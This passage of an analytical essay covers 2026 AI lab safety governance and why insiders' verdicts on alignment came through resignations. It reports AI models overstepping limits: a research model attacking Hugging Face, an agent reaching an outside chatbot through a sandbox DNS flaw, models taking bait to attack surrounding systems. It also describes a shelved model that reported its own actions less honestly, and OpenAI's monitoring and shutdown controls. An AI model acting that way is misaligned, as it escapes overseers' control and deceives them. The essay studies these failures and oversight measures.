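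| Some training at Anthropic | Partly the July open letter | — | — | Apparently not |

The clearest case of a rule taking effect came on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then an upcoming model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this prompted OpenAI to expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra work that met the requirements continued.

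OpenAI had set the threshold well before anyone knew which model would reach it, and it acted before it was sure that Astra had. But it had not defined the standard for a Critical model, so it had to write the requirements for ending the halt during the halt itself. A company in that position can adjust the requirements to fit its schedule.

The wider August pause is harder to credit to the Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes it to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

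The halt rule depends on how capable a model is, and it probably did not apply to the model behind the attack. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reported that the attack came mainly from an internal research model about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. If the research model belonged in the same class, the Framework required security controls but no halt, even though the model had just broken into another company. Much of the August pause was therefore a decision OpenAI's leaders made after the incident. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI told reporters the measures were part of a general tightening as models improved, and not only a reaction to the breach.

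OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It also said the security work had delayed its research. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack cost $4 million to $15 million. Leike had complained when he left in 2024 that safety lost out to products. In August 2026 OpenAI accepted delays for safety, but only after a serious public failure.

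The delay to Astra was fairly short. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra the first Critical model and judged its safeguards good enough for release in *Path to Astra* (2026). The model launched two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, alongside OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

OpenAI had evidence of progress from those weeks. It built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the Hugging Face attack, with bait that let a model attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol took the bait in 56% of trials when it ran without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement on a known failure, but Astra may have recognised some of the bait as a test, and different tasks might prompt it to attack in ways that OpenAI had not anticipated.

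### The September pause and the shelved launch

On 20 September an agent being trained on a search task found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot through a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it, 日本時事新聞 reports.

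OpenAI had written a rule for this situation a month earlier. If the monitors reported a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were supposed to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Reaching the internet from an isolated environment presumably counted as such a breach, in which case staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours.

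OpenAI's leaders then did much more than the rule required, stopping all training and evaluation of their most capable models for eleven days. They said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). This left the company to decide when it was confident enough.

During the pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of the model it had released that month. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". The new version was more persistent, which is useful on difficult tasks but dangerous when the model ought to stop and ask. Kanchwala, in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which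 tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it honestly reported what it had done.

Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. OpenAI confirmed the decision to shelve it the day before its annual developer conference, an awkward time to announce that a product wasn't ready. The decision is the strongest evidence that OpenAI was by then willing to give up a launch for safety. It is also the only halt in the table that followed from a measurement of alignment. OpenAI's other halts followed from dangerous capabilities or an escape.

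It is less clear that a rule required it. Jain called the company's bar "extremely high", but OpenAI had not published a passing score for either evaluation. Altman and Brockman had mentioned a "safety bar for releases" in 2024 without saying how high it was. Outsiders still could not tell how far GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short or whether an earlier model would have passed.

The result also shows that progress on alignment can reverse quickly. On 1 September OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope. Four weeks later, the next version was worse at this. One result doesn't establish a trend, but it counts against assuming that each new model will be better behaved than the last.

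### Anthropic's pause

Much less is known about Anthropic. Nolan reported that it paused some training that summer, partly in response to the July letter, which suggests that it chose to pause rather than that its own rules required it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the company in mid-August as insisting that its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Both accounts can be true if the pause was small or if Anthropic changed its mind.

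### Safety cases and staged reviews

OpenAI announced stricter procedures on the day it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documents before developers continue any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases like those for aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI called this standard "an aspirational north star" and admitted that AI would be harder to analyse, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

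Several senior people would review each safety case, and each could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) lists the reviewers as a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers responsible for a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. OpenAI also wanted to be able to trace everything a misaligned model had helped to produce, such as training data or grades for other models, to keep its faults from spreading to later models. Mowshowitz had worried in 2023 about errors passing along a chain of models, and tracing would help to limit them once someone noticed the misalignment.

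An individual veto is stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's power to recommend, because a single reviewer with doubts can stop a run, whereas under the Framework a leader can overrule the whole group. But OpenAI was still turning the guidelines into a working process in late September. Three days after it published the guidelines, news broke that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang, who had helped lead its work on safety cases.

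On 18 November the company published OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides a model's life into three stages. A model must pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next one. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. 日本時事新聞 describes the stages as follows:

1. In research, staff train and test the model in isolation from the internet. OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and its strongest models keep trying to break out so that engineers can find the gaps.
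2. In internal deployment, employees use the model for ordinary work. It can now reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages, so OpenAI first tests its alignment and how easily people can monitor it.
3. In external deployment, the public uses it. OpenAI runs more tests, brings in outside testers for its most capable models, and afterwards looks for misuse across accounts.

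If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. It can also stop a model faster than it could in September. A central system called Control Room cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs. The work stops automatically if the monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Otherwise, someone has to give the order.

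OpenAI explained that it relies on containment during research because alignment alone can't yet be trusted to prevent harm. The precaution is sensible, and the explanation is the company's most informative statement about its alignment work since the Superalignment team closed. It shows that more than three years into the team's four-year plan, OpenAI would not rely on its alignment methods alone while training a model.

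### Limits that several companies could share

Stricter rules at one company do little about the race that Brundage and Coxon described. On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would rise as people grew more capable and more confident in safety. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a developer that reached a limit would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would concern people's ability to monitor a model, an ability that Korbak and his colleagues had warned was getting worse. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

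They suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate, and developers can track it throughout pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached a perplexity limit could therefore keep making its models more capable by expanding this kind of training, which had made Leike nervous in early 2025. The other tests that OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to detect those gains.

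### What happened to the 2027 goal

All the rules and proposals so far test a model or a single training run. None required OpenAI to ask whether its general approach to alignment was working. Suppose five new models in a row fail an alignment test, and OpenAI retrains each one until it passes. The company has followed its rules every time, yet five failures in a row might mean that its methods are falling behind. To use these failures as a test of its general approach, OpenAI would have to say in advance how many would lead it to change that approach.

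A company whose alignment research is failing can also pass tests of its models by containing them more tightly. This may be the right approach for a while, but good results from containment today are weak evidence that anyone has solved the problem the Superalignment team took on.

The four-year goal that OpenAI set in July 2023 was its only dated test of the plan, and there is no sign that the company is reporting on it. The announcements of 18 August and 1 September 2026 discuss alignment at some length but don't mention the goal. The titles of the nine posts dated from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page don't mention it either. Those posts concern particular models, monitoring, teenagers' safety and similar subjects. A progress report could exist elsewhere, but OpenAI has not displayed one prominently.

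The deadline for the goal itself is July 2027, so OpenAI isn't overdue. Leike's target dates for milestones, mid-2025 and mid-2026, have passed, but he gave them in an interview and OpenAI never published them as commitments. Leike had said the team must tell the public if it failed. Now that the team is gone, it is unclear who at OpenAI would do so.

OpenAI has kept setting dated goals for its models' abilities. In October 2025 it said it aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Leike had wanted an automated alignment researcher mostly finished by mid-2026. OpenAI's new target date for an AI researcher is eight months after the deadline for the whole Superalignment plan. Leike had allowed for a delay, but only if models were still too weak to help with research.

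An automated researcher good enough to meet the March 2028 goal might well also reach the Framework's Critical threshold for self-improvement. A model reaches that threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. Under the April 2025 rules, OpenAI would then have to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. For cybersecurity, it specified them only after Astra had made this necessary. The company said in August that it was rewriting the Framework, so this rule may change before then.

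## Why the judgments came through resignations, and what they show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a rule requiring it to report whether its general approach to alignment was working, so outsiders have had to rely largely on what people said when they left. A resignation only proves that someone preferred to leave, and people leave jobs for many reasons. Its strength as evidence that the research was failing depends on how much more likely the person was to resign if it was failing than if it was going well.

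### How much one resignation proves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outsider thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's alignment approach is failing. A senior researcher then resigns and criticises the company. The outsider thinks this was 40% likely if the approach was failing and 10% likely if it was not.

Among 1,000 companies like this one, the approach would be failing at 300, and the researcher would resign in protest at 120 of those. The researcher would also resign in protest at 70 of the 700 where the approach is not failing. Of these 190 protest resignations, 120, or 63%, would happen at a company whose approach was failing. One resignation therefore roughly doubles the outsider's initial 30% estimate that the approach is failing.

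This calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The resignation was four times as likely if the approach was failing as if it wasn't (40% against 10%), so the likelihood ratio is four. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 12 to 7, which is 63% again.

If a second researcher independently reaches the same conclusion and also resigns, the odds rise by another factor of four, to 48 to 7, or about 87%. But someone may also resign because a friend has left or the project has lost its leader, and would probably have done so however the research was going. If the second departure is only 1.2 times as likely when the approach is failing, the estimate rises from 63% to about 67%. Even three such departures would raise it only to about 75%, compared with 87% for one more independent critic.

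Most of the departures from OpenAI were only partly independent of one another. Gretchen Krueger's was among the most independent, because she resigned before she heard about Leike's and Sutskever's resignations, but all three had lived through the same board crisis. Rosie Campbell left partly because Miles Brundage had.

The 10% in the example is the chance that one particular researcher, chosen in advance, would resign in protest from a healthy programme. News reports, however, cover whoever leaves. On a team of 20 where each person independently has that 10% chance, at least one will resign in protest 88% of the time even though the work is going well. If the approach is failing, someone almost certainly will. An outsider who learns only that somebody on the team resigned in protest should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the approach is failing from 30% to about 33%.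 Leike's resignation is much stronger evidence, because he was one of the team's two leaders and an obvious person to watch.

### What the complaint was about

The content of a complaint matters as much as its existence. Suppose a complaint about compute is 40% likely at a company that neglects alignment research and 10% likely at one that supports it. The complaint is then good evidence about the company's priorities. But a shortage of chips has little to do with whether scalable oversight would work with enough funding. The same complaint might be 22% likely if the technique is unsound and 20% likely if it is sound, since managers may be slightly readier to refuse compute to methods that disappoint them. Someone who thought there was a 30% chance that the technique was unsound should then raise that estimate to only 32%.

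An approach can fail because the method doesn't work or because the company never gives it a proper try. Leike's complaints were about the company, so they gave outsiders reason to doubt that OpenAI would reach its goal by 2027, but almost no evidence about whether anyone else could reach it with the same methods. The Metaculus forecast that fell to 3% after he left was about an announcement by OpenAI, so forecasters could lower it without thinking any worse of scalable oversight.

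### Sacrifice, silence and job offers

People tend to believe someone who has given something up. Jennet Kirkpatrick, who has written about people who use their departures to bring about political change, told ASU Now (2018) that a principled resignation is a significant political act because "it involves sacrifice."

Suppose speaking out in this example becomes more expensive, and people with mild doubts are the first to keep quiet. The chance of a critical resignation might then fall from 40% to 20% if the approach is failing, and from 10% to 2% if it is not. One resignation would now raise the outsider's estimate that the approach is failing from 30% to 81%. If nobody resigns, the estimate falls only to 26%, compared with 22% when people can speak freely. OpenAI's old exit contract therefore made Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign more convincing and his colleagues' silence less reassuring.

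A critic's willingness to give up a lot by resigning is better evidence that they are sincere than that they are right. Someone who is certain but wrong will do the same, so the 2% may be too low and the 81% too high.

Attractive job offers make a resignation weaker evidence. If rivals are eager to hire alignment researchers, more of them will leave whatever the state of the research. Suppose the two chances rise to 50% and 30%. A critical resignation then raises the outsider's estimate from 30% to only 42%. Personal conflict weakens the evidence in the same way. Sutskever left six months after he lost a fight over who should run OpenAI, so his exit is weak evidence about alignment.

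Staying at a company is weak evidence that someone approves of it, as the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July 2026 letter showed. Some people stay because they are waiting for their shares to vest, feel loyal to colleagues, or think they can do more good inside. Others are satisfied, but reporters have little reason to write about them, so press coverage makes a company look more divided than it is.

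### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman studied this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change things by complaining or proposing something better, which he called voice. Exit is usually easy for an individual, while voice takes time and effort and may not work. Loyalty makes leaving harder, so loyal people tend to keep trying voice for longer.

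Exit also conveys less information. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, a summary of the theory, describes it as a crude and sometimes uninterpretable message, because someone who leaves a group may have a complaint or may simply have moved to another town. Lilian Weng's departure from OpenAI was ambiguous in this way. Leike and Brundage avoided the problem by explaining why they left, but leaving has another drawback, which Kirkpatrick described as a loss of participation and voice. They could speak more freely but no longer took part in the decisions they were criticising.

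Hirschman noticed that competition, which economists usually welcome, can make this worse. According to *Exit strategies*, a *strategy+business* article on his ideas, most managers would rather see a dissident leave than argue with them. Firms in a competitive industry may therefore "trade malcontents back and forth without improving". If people had fewer places to go, more would stay and argue, and the organisation would be more likely to improve.

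Alignment research in 2024 fits this description well. The field was small, its leading researchers could easily find work, and Anthropic hired several of OpenAI's critics. Hirschman also observed that the customers who care most about a product are the most likely to leave. If the same is true of employees, a company whose safety work is getting worse will first lose the people most likely to object. William Saunders described something similar at OpenAI, where many of the people who had won a firmer promise about releasing dangerous models later left.

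A threat to leave can make voice much stronger. Brown University gives the example of George Shultz, the US secretary of state, in 1986. The Reagan administration had announced lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. Shultz told reporters that he would leave the minute the government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly backed down, and he kept his job.

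Threatening to resign works when the employer badly needs the person. OpenAI's staff had that leverage in November 2023, when they threatened to quit and helped bring Altman back. The Superalignment team had much less, with about 20 people working on a problem that did not yet affect any product. Its leaders could embarrass the company only once, by leaving.

### Why officials rarely resign in protest

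In their 1975 book *Resignation in Protest*, Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck studied senior officials who resigned in the United States and Britain during the twentieth century. Time's short review, also titled *Resignation in Protest*, compares the departing Americans to guests at a bad party who are "too polite to say so". Shapiro's much longer and more critical *Book Review* (1976) gives the main figures.

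| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who resigned and protested publicly | 8.7% | 53.8% |
| Protesters who later regained an equal or higher post | 3% | 45.2% |
| Quiet leavers who later regained an equal or higher post | 20% | 41.7% |

Weisband and Franck blamed an American ethic of "team play", which punishes people who criticise their former colleagues. Americans who left quietly were almost seven times as likely to regain an equal post as those who protested, while in Britain protesters did slightly better. British ministers also sit in Parliament, so they still have a job and a place to speak after they resign. Weisband and Franck wanted to give Americans the same security by amending the Constitution so that cabinet members came from Congress and kept their seats.

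Shapiro doubted that the statistics proved much. Someone who left quietly might have had moral reasons or might just have been tired of Washington, and a protester might never have wanted another government post. He also thought protesters' own accounts needed checking, because people who resign in protest want to justify themselves. His best example is Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. Few people knew that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House seek a compromise that would have limited Cox's access to evidence.

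Resigning in protest has become less unusual in Washington since then. Clark (2021) describes officials who resigned under the first Trump administration and often explained their decision in moral terms. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, a count by the watchdog group CREW, lists 72 officials who resigned publicly in Trump's second term. They include 21 employees of the former US Digital Service who left together and published a joint letter. Leaving as a group makes the decision less lonely, but it also means an outsider should not count their resignations as 21 independent judgments.

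Alignment researchers are in some ways closer to British ministers than to American officials. A competitor could give them both a job and a platform, as Anthropic did for Leike within two weeks. At OpenAI they risked their shares more than their careers. By Weisband and Franck's reasoning, we should expect them to protest more often than American officials once their shares are no longer at risk.

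Most of the ten people who resigned between 2024 and early 2026 publicly criticised something, but this can't be compared with the 8.7%, because several of them became known by speaking out. A fair comparison would need a list of everyone who left, a record of what each of them said, and a definition of public protest. Weisband and Franck counted criticism that was "reasonably loud, clear, and, above all, attributable", made from six months before the resignation to two years after it. Saunders would count as a protester under this rule, even though he first answered "no comment".

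### Why no test gave the verdict

At least six reasons could explain why people learned about alignment work at these companies from individuals instead of from a test. The table shows whether each reason helps explain four of the verdicts. Only Hubinger was still in his job when he gave his verdict.

| Possible reason | Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Leike, May 2024 | Brundage, October 2024 | Hubinger, September 2026 |
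|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test was due yet | No | No | No | Yes |
| The tests did not cover the complaint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The judges worked for the company they judged | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI had dissolved the team that would have reported | No | Partly | No | No |
| Internal complaints had failed | Unknown | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Speaking was costly | No | No | Partly | No |

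An earlier deadline for OpenAI's four-year goal would have made little difference in 2024, although the company could not formally miss the goal until July 2027. If the team had faced a research review that April, it would probably have passed by Leike's own standard of local progress. Leike would still have been short of compute and at odds with OpenAI's leaders, and he would probably still have resigned in May. Kokotajlo and Brundage were not complaining about a research result either.

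A larger reason the judgments came through resignations is that the 2023 tests measured whether the research had succeeded, while the people who left in 2024 objected to how OpenAI divided its resources, set its priorities or kept its promises. A simple test could have covered one of those complaints. If OpenAI had published a schedule for delivering the promised compute and reported each quarter what the team received, any shortfall would have been visible by early 2024, without anyone having to solve a research problem or leave the company. Kokotajlo's complaint, that he had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave in the future, is harder to test, although a record of skipped safety reviews would have been relevant.

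The companies also employed nearly everyone who could judge them. Leike told Filan he feared a case where experts disagree about whether a model is safe to release. In that case, the company's leaders have the final say, and an employee who disagrees with them can accept the decision, keep arguing or leave.

A company can withdraw a safety standard it sets for itself. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed from its charter a pledge to halt development of its models if it failed to control their risks. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change. But a company has the strongest reason to drop such a pledge when keeping it would hurt the company, which is also when the pledge is most useful.

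After OpenAI dissolved the team, nobody at the company clearly had the job of judging whether the research had reached Leike's milestones, which helps explain what happened afterwards. The dissolution can't explain why Kokotajlo left a month before it, and it only partly explains Leike's departure, since OpenAI said it had begun moving his staff weeks earlier.

Hirschman's theory fits Leike best, because he left after OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused what his team asked for. Saunders left even though he and his colleagues had won their argument over the Preparedness Framework, so voice can change a company's rules without restoring confidence in the people who apply them.

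A company can also listen to its critics without doing what they want. In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) described this happening in the US government, where he worked as an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House between 1961 and 1966. George Ball, the undersecretary of state, had doubts about the war, and his colleagues encouraged him to act as the in-house devil's advocate and occasionally asked for his objections. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given him a full hearing. The war kept escalating. Thomson called this treatment of critics "the domestication of dissenters" and admitted that he enjoyed being called his own boss's "favorite dove".

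Thomson also described the "effectiveness" trap, in which an official repeatedly keeps quiet on one issue to preserve his influence for the next. He doesn't resign, because outside the government he would lose even a small chance of preventing something bad. Thomson thought the trap was worse in a country where a minister who resigned had no seat in parliament to return to. If the same thing happens in AI companies, many employees with serious doubts will say little in public while they still hope to be useful, and outsiders will hear from them only after they have given up. Brundage explained that he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought they needed to do. That is consistent with this pattern, though he did not say that they had ignored him.

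The risk of speaking out is a poor explanation for the resignations that became public, because the clause in OpenAI's contract applied to people who left and so should have made criticism through resignation rarer. The risk does help explain why people like Saunders gave their reasons only after OpenAI dropped the clause, although Leike's thread and the press coverage had also made speaking out easier by then.

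The 2024 complaints therefore came through resignations mainly because no test covered them and, at least in Leike's case, because arguing inside the company had failed. The lack of a company verdict since then has more to do with who controls the tests and who has to report on them.

### The view that no test was due

A defender of the companies could say that the resignations need no special explanation. People in every large organisation argue about budgets and priorities, and some of those who lose leave. Research on superintelligence was at an early stage, and few research managers would commit, after ten months, to a result that would make them give up. OpenAI could reasonably decide that the work would go better inside other teams, and Leike was soon doing the same research elsewhere.

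Hubinger's technical assessment gives this view some support. In the essay he posted as evhub, he compares the possible difficulty of alignment to several things, including the Apollo programme, and thinks it could still be that hard because researchers "haven't received much evidence to rule that regime out". If the evidence so far fits both an easy problem and a very hard one, OpenAI could not have learned from a test in 2024 or 2025 which one it faced. Leike made a related point when he told Filan that the team's work would still be useful evidence about the problem if alignment turned out to be much harder than he expected.

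Ordinary disagreement explains several departures well, including those of Brundage, who mostly wanted more freedom to publish, and Zoë Hitzig, who objected to OpenAI's advertising plans. It explains the break-up of the Superalignment team much less well. OpenAI could have reported on the promised compute without waiting for any scientific result. When it announced the team, it also warned that superintelligence "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", so it owes the public a fuller explanation than it would for an ordinary reorganisation.

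Outsiders often can't tell which kind of dispute they are looking at. When OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni in 2026, it said the decision was "not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called the matter a breach of trust and said it could not do its work without a high degree of trust. Balesni believed they had lost their jobs "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

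Both sides may have been sincere. If Balesni shared information because he thought safety required it, he could see the dismissal as punishment for safety work while his managers saw a broken rule. Shapiro described a similar problem in government, where a president often can't fully answer a critic without revealing secrets. The president attacks the critic's credibility instead, and the public ends up arguing about the person rather than the policy. At OpenAI, too, much of the discussion was about whether three researchers were trustworthy rather than about their warning that models were becoming harder to monitor.

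### Critics who stayed

The events of September 2026 suggest that resignations may not be the main way to learn what insiders think. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with much of what he said but kept their jobs. Nolan noted that resignations with dramatic warnings were already fairly common in the industry, and that this one stood out for its support from senior people who stayed.

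People with similar beliefs about the danger made opposite choices. Coxon thought he should not take part, while Hubinger believed Anthropic was doing its best. Whether someone resigns therefore depends heavily on what they think leaving or staying would achieve. Resignation counts partly reflect those beliefs, so an outsider would learn more about alignment from what Hubinger and Coxon said about the research.

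Hubinger's statement that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is weaker evidence of failure than it sounds. If 90% of companies with failing approaches and 70% of those with sound but unfinished ones would have no such plan, an outsider who put the chance that Anthropic's approach was failing at 30% should raise it to only about 36% after hearing the statement. His further comment that Anthropic was not clearly on track is more informative because it concerns the direction of the work.

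In Hirschman's theory, people who care about an organisation are more likely to stay and complain when leaving is unattractive, which may be one reason he and Marks spoke without leaving. In 2024 an alignment researcher who was unhappy at OpenAI could move to Anthropic, which had a better reputation for safety. It was much less obvious where someone unhappy with Anthropic should go in 2026, and Coxon left the industry altogether. The theory fits the 394 OpenAI employees who signed the July letter less well, since some of them could presumably have moved. They were also protected by their numbers, because an employer can't easily single out one person among hundreds.

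Speaking out had probably also become easier because the danger was no longer hypothetical. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an employee who worried about losing control of AI could point to a public event without revealing a company secret. The dismissals that autumn may have reversed some of this progress. If OpenAI's staff are now afraid to disagree openly, as Korbak and colleagues feared, more internal criticism will again reach the public only when someone leaves.

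There is a respectable case for staying. When Richardson and his deputy resigned in 1973, the order to dismiss Cox passed to Robert Bork, the solicitor general. Bork opposed it too, but he carried it out because he feared another resignation would cripple the Justice Department. He then kept the special prosecution force running and appointed a new prosecutor, who continued the investigation. Shapiro thought this took at least as much courage as resigning. The comparison is imperfect, because Bork knew that someone would carry out the order whatever he did, whereas Coxon and his former colleagues disagreed about whether AI development would go ahead in much the same way without a particular company or researcher.

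Staying can also make it easier for a company to carry on as before. Thomson and a colleague spent much of their time answering critics of the Vietnam War, because officials thought doubters would be the most persuasive at it. An AI company could similarly use its worried employees as proof that it takes the danger seriously, whether or not they want this. The Tufts summary of Hirschman is harsher, describing loyalty to a sufficiently unjust group as complicity.

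Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has domesticated its critics, because a company that listens to them and one that merely tolerates them will both let them speak. The company's next actions should show the difference. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training in 2026 partly because of the July letter, and both promised more access for outside evaluators after Coxon's thread, so the critics had achieved more than Thomson's doves. But OpenAI began training a stronger model within about a month of the letter, and neither company agreed to stop if its alignment research fell behind. Ball's colleagues had also listened to him, and Thomson acknowledged that the war might have escalated faster without Ball.

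Hubinger and Marks can still see the results of Anthropic's next alignment experiments and argue about what to do with them. Coxon can say whatever his confidentiality obligations allow, but his knowledge of the company's research will soon be out of date.
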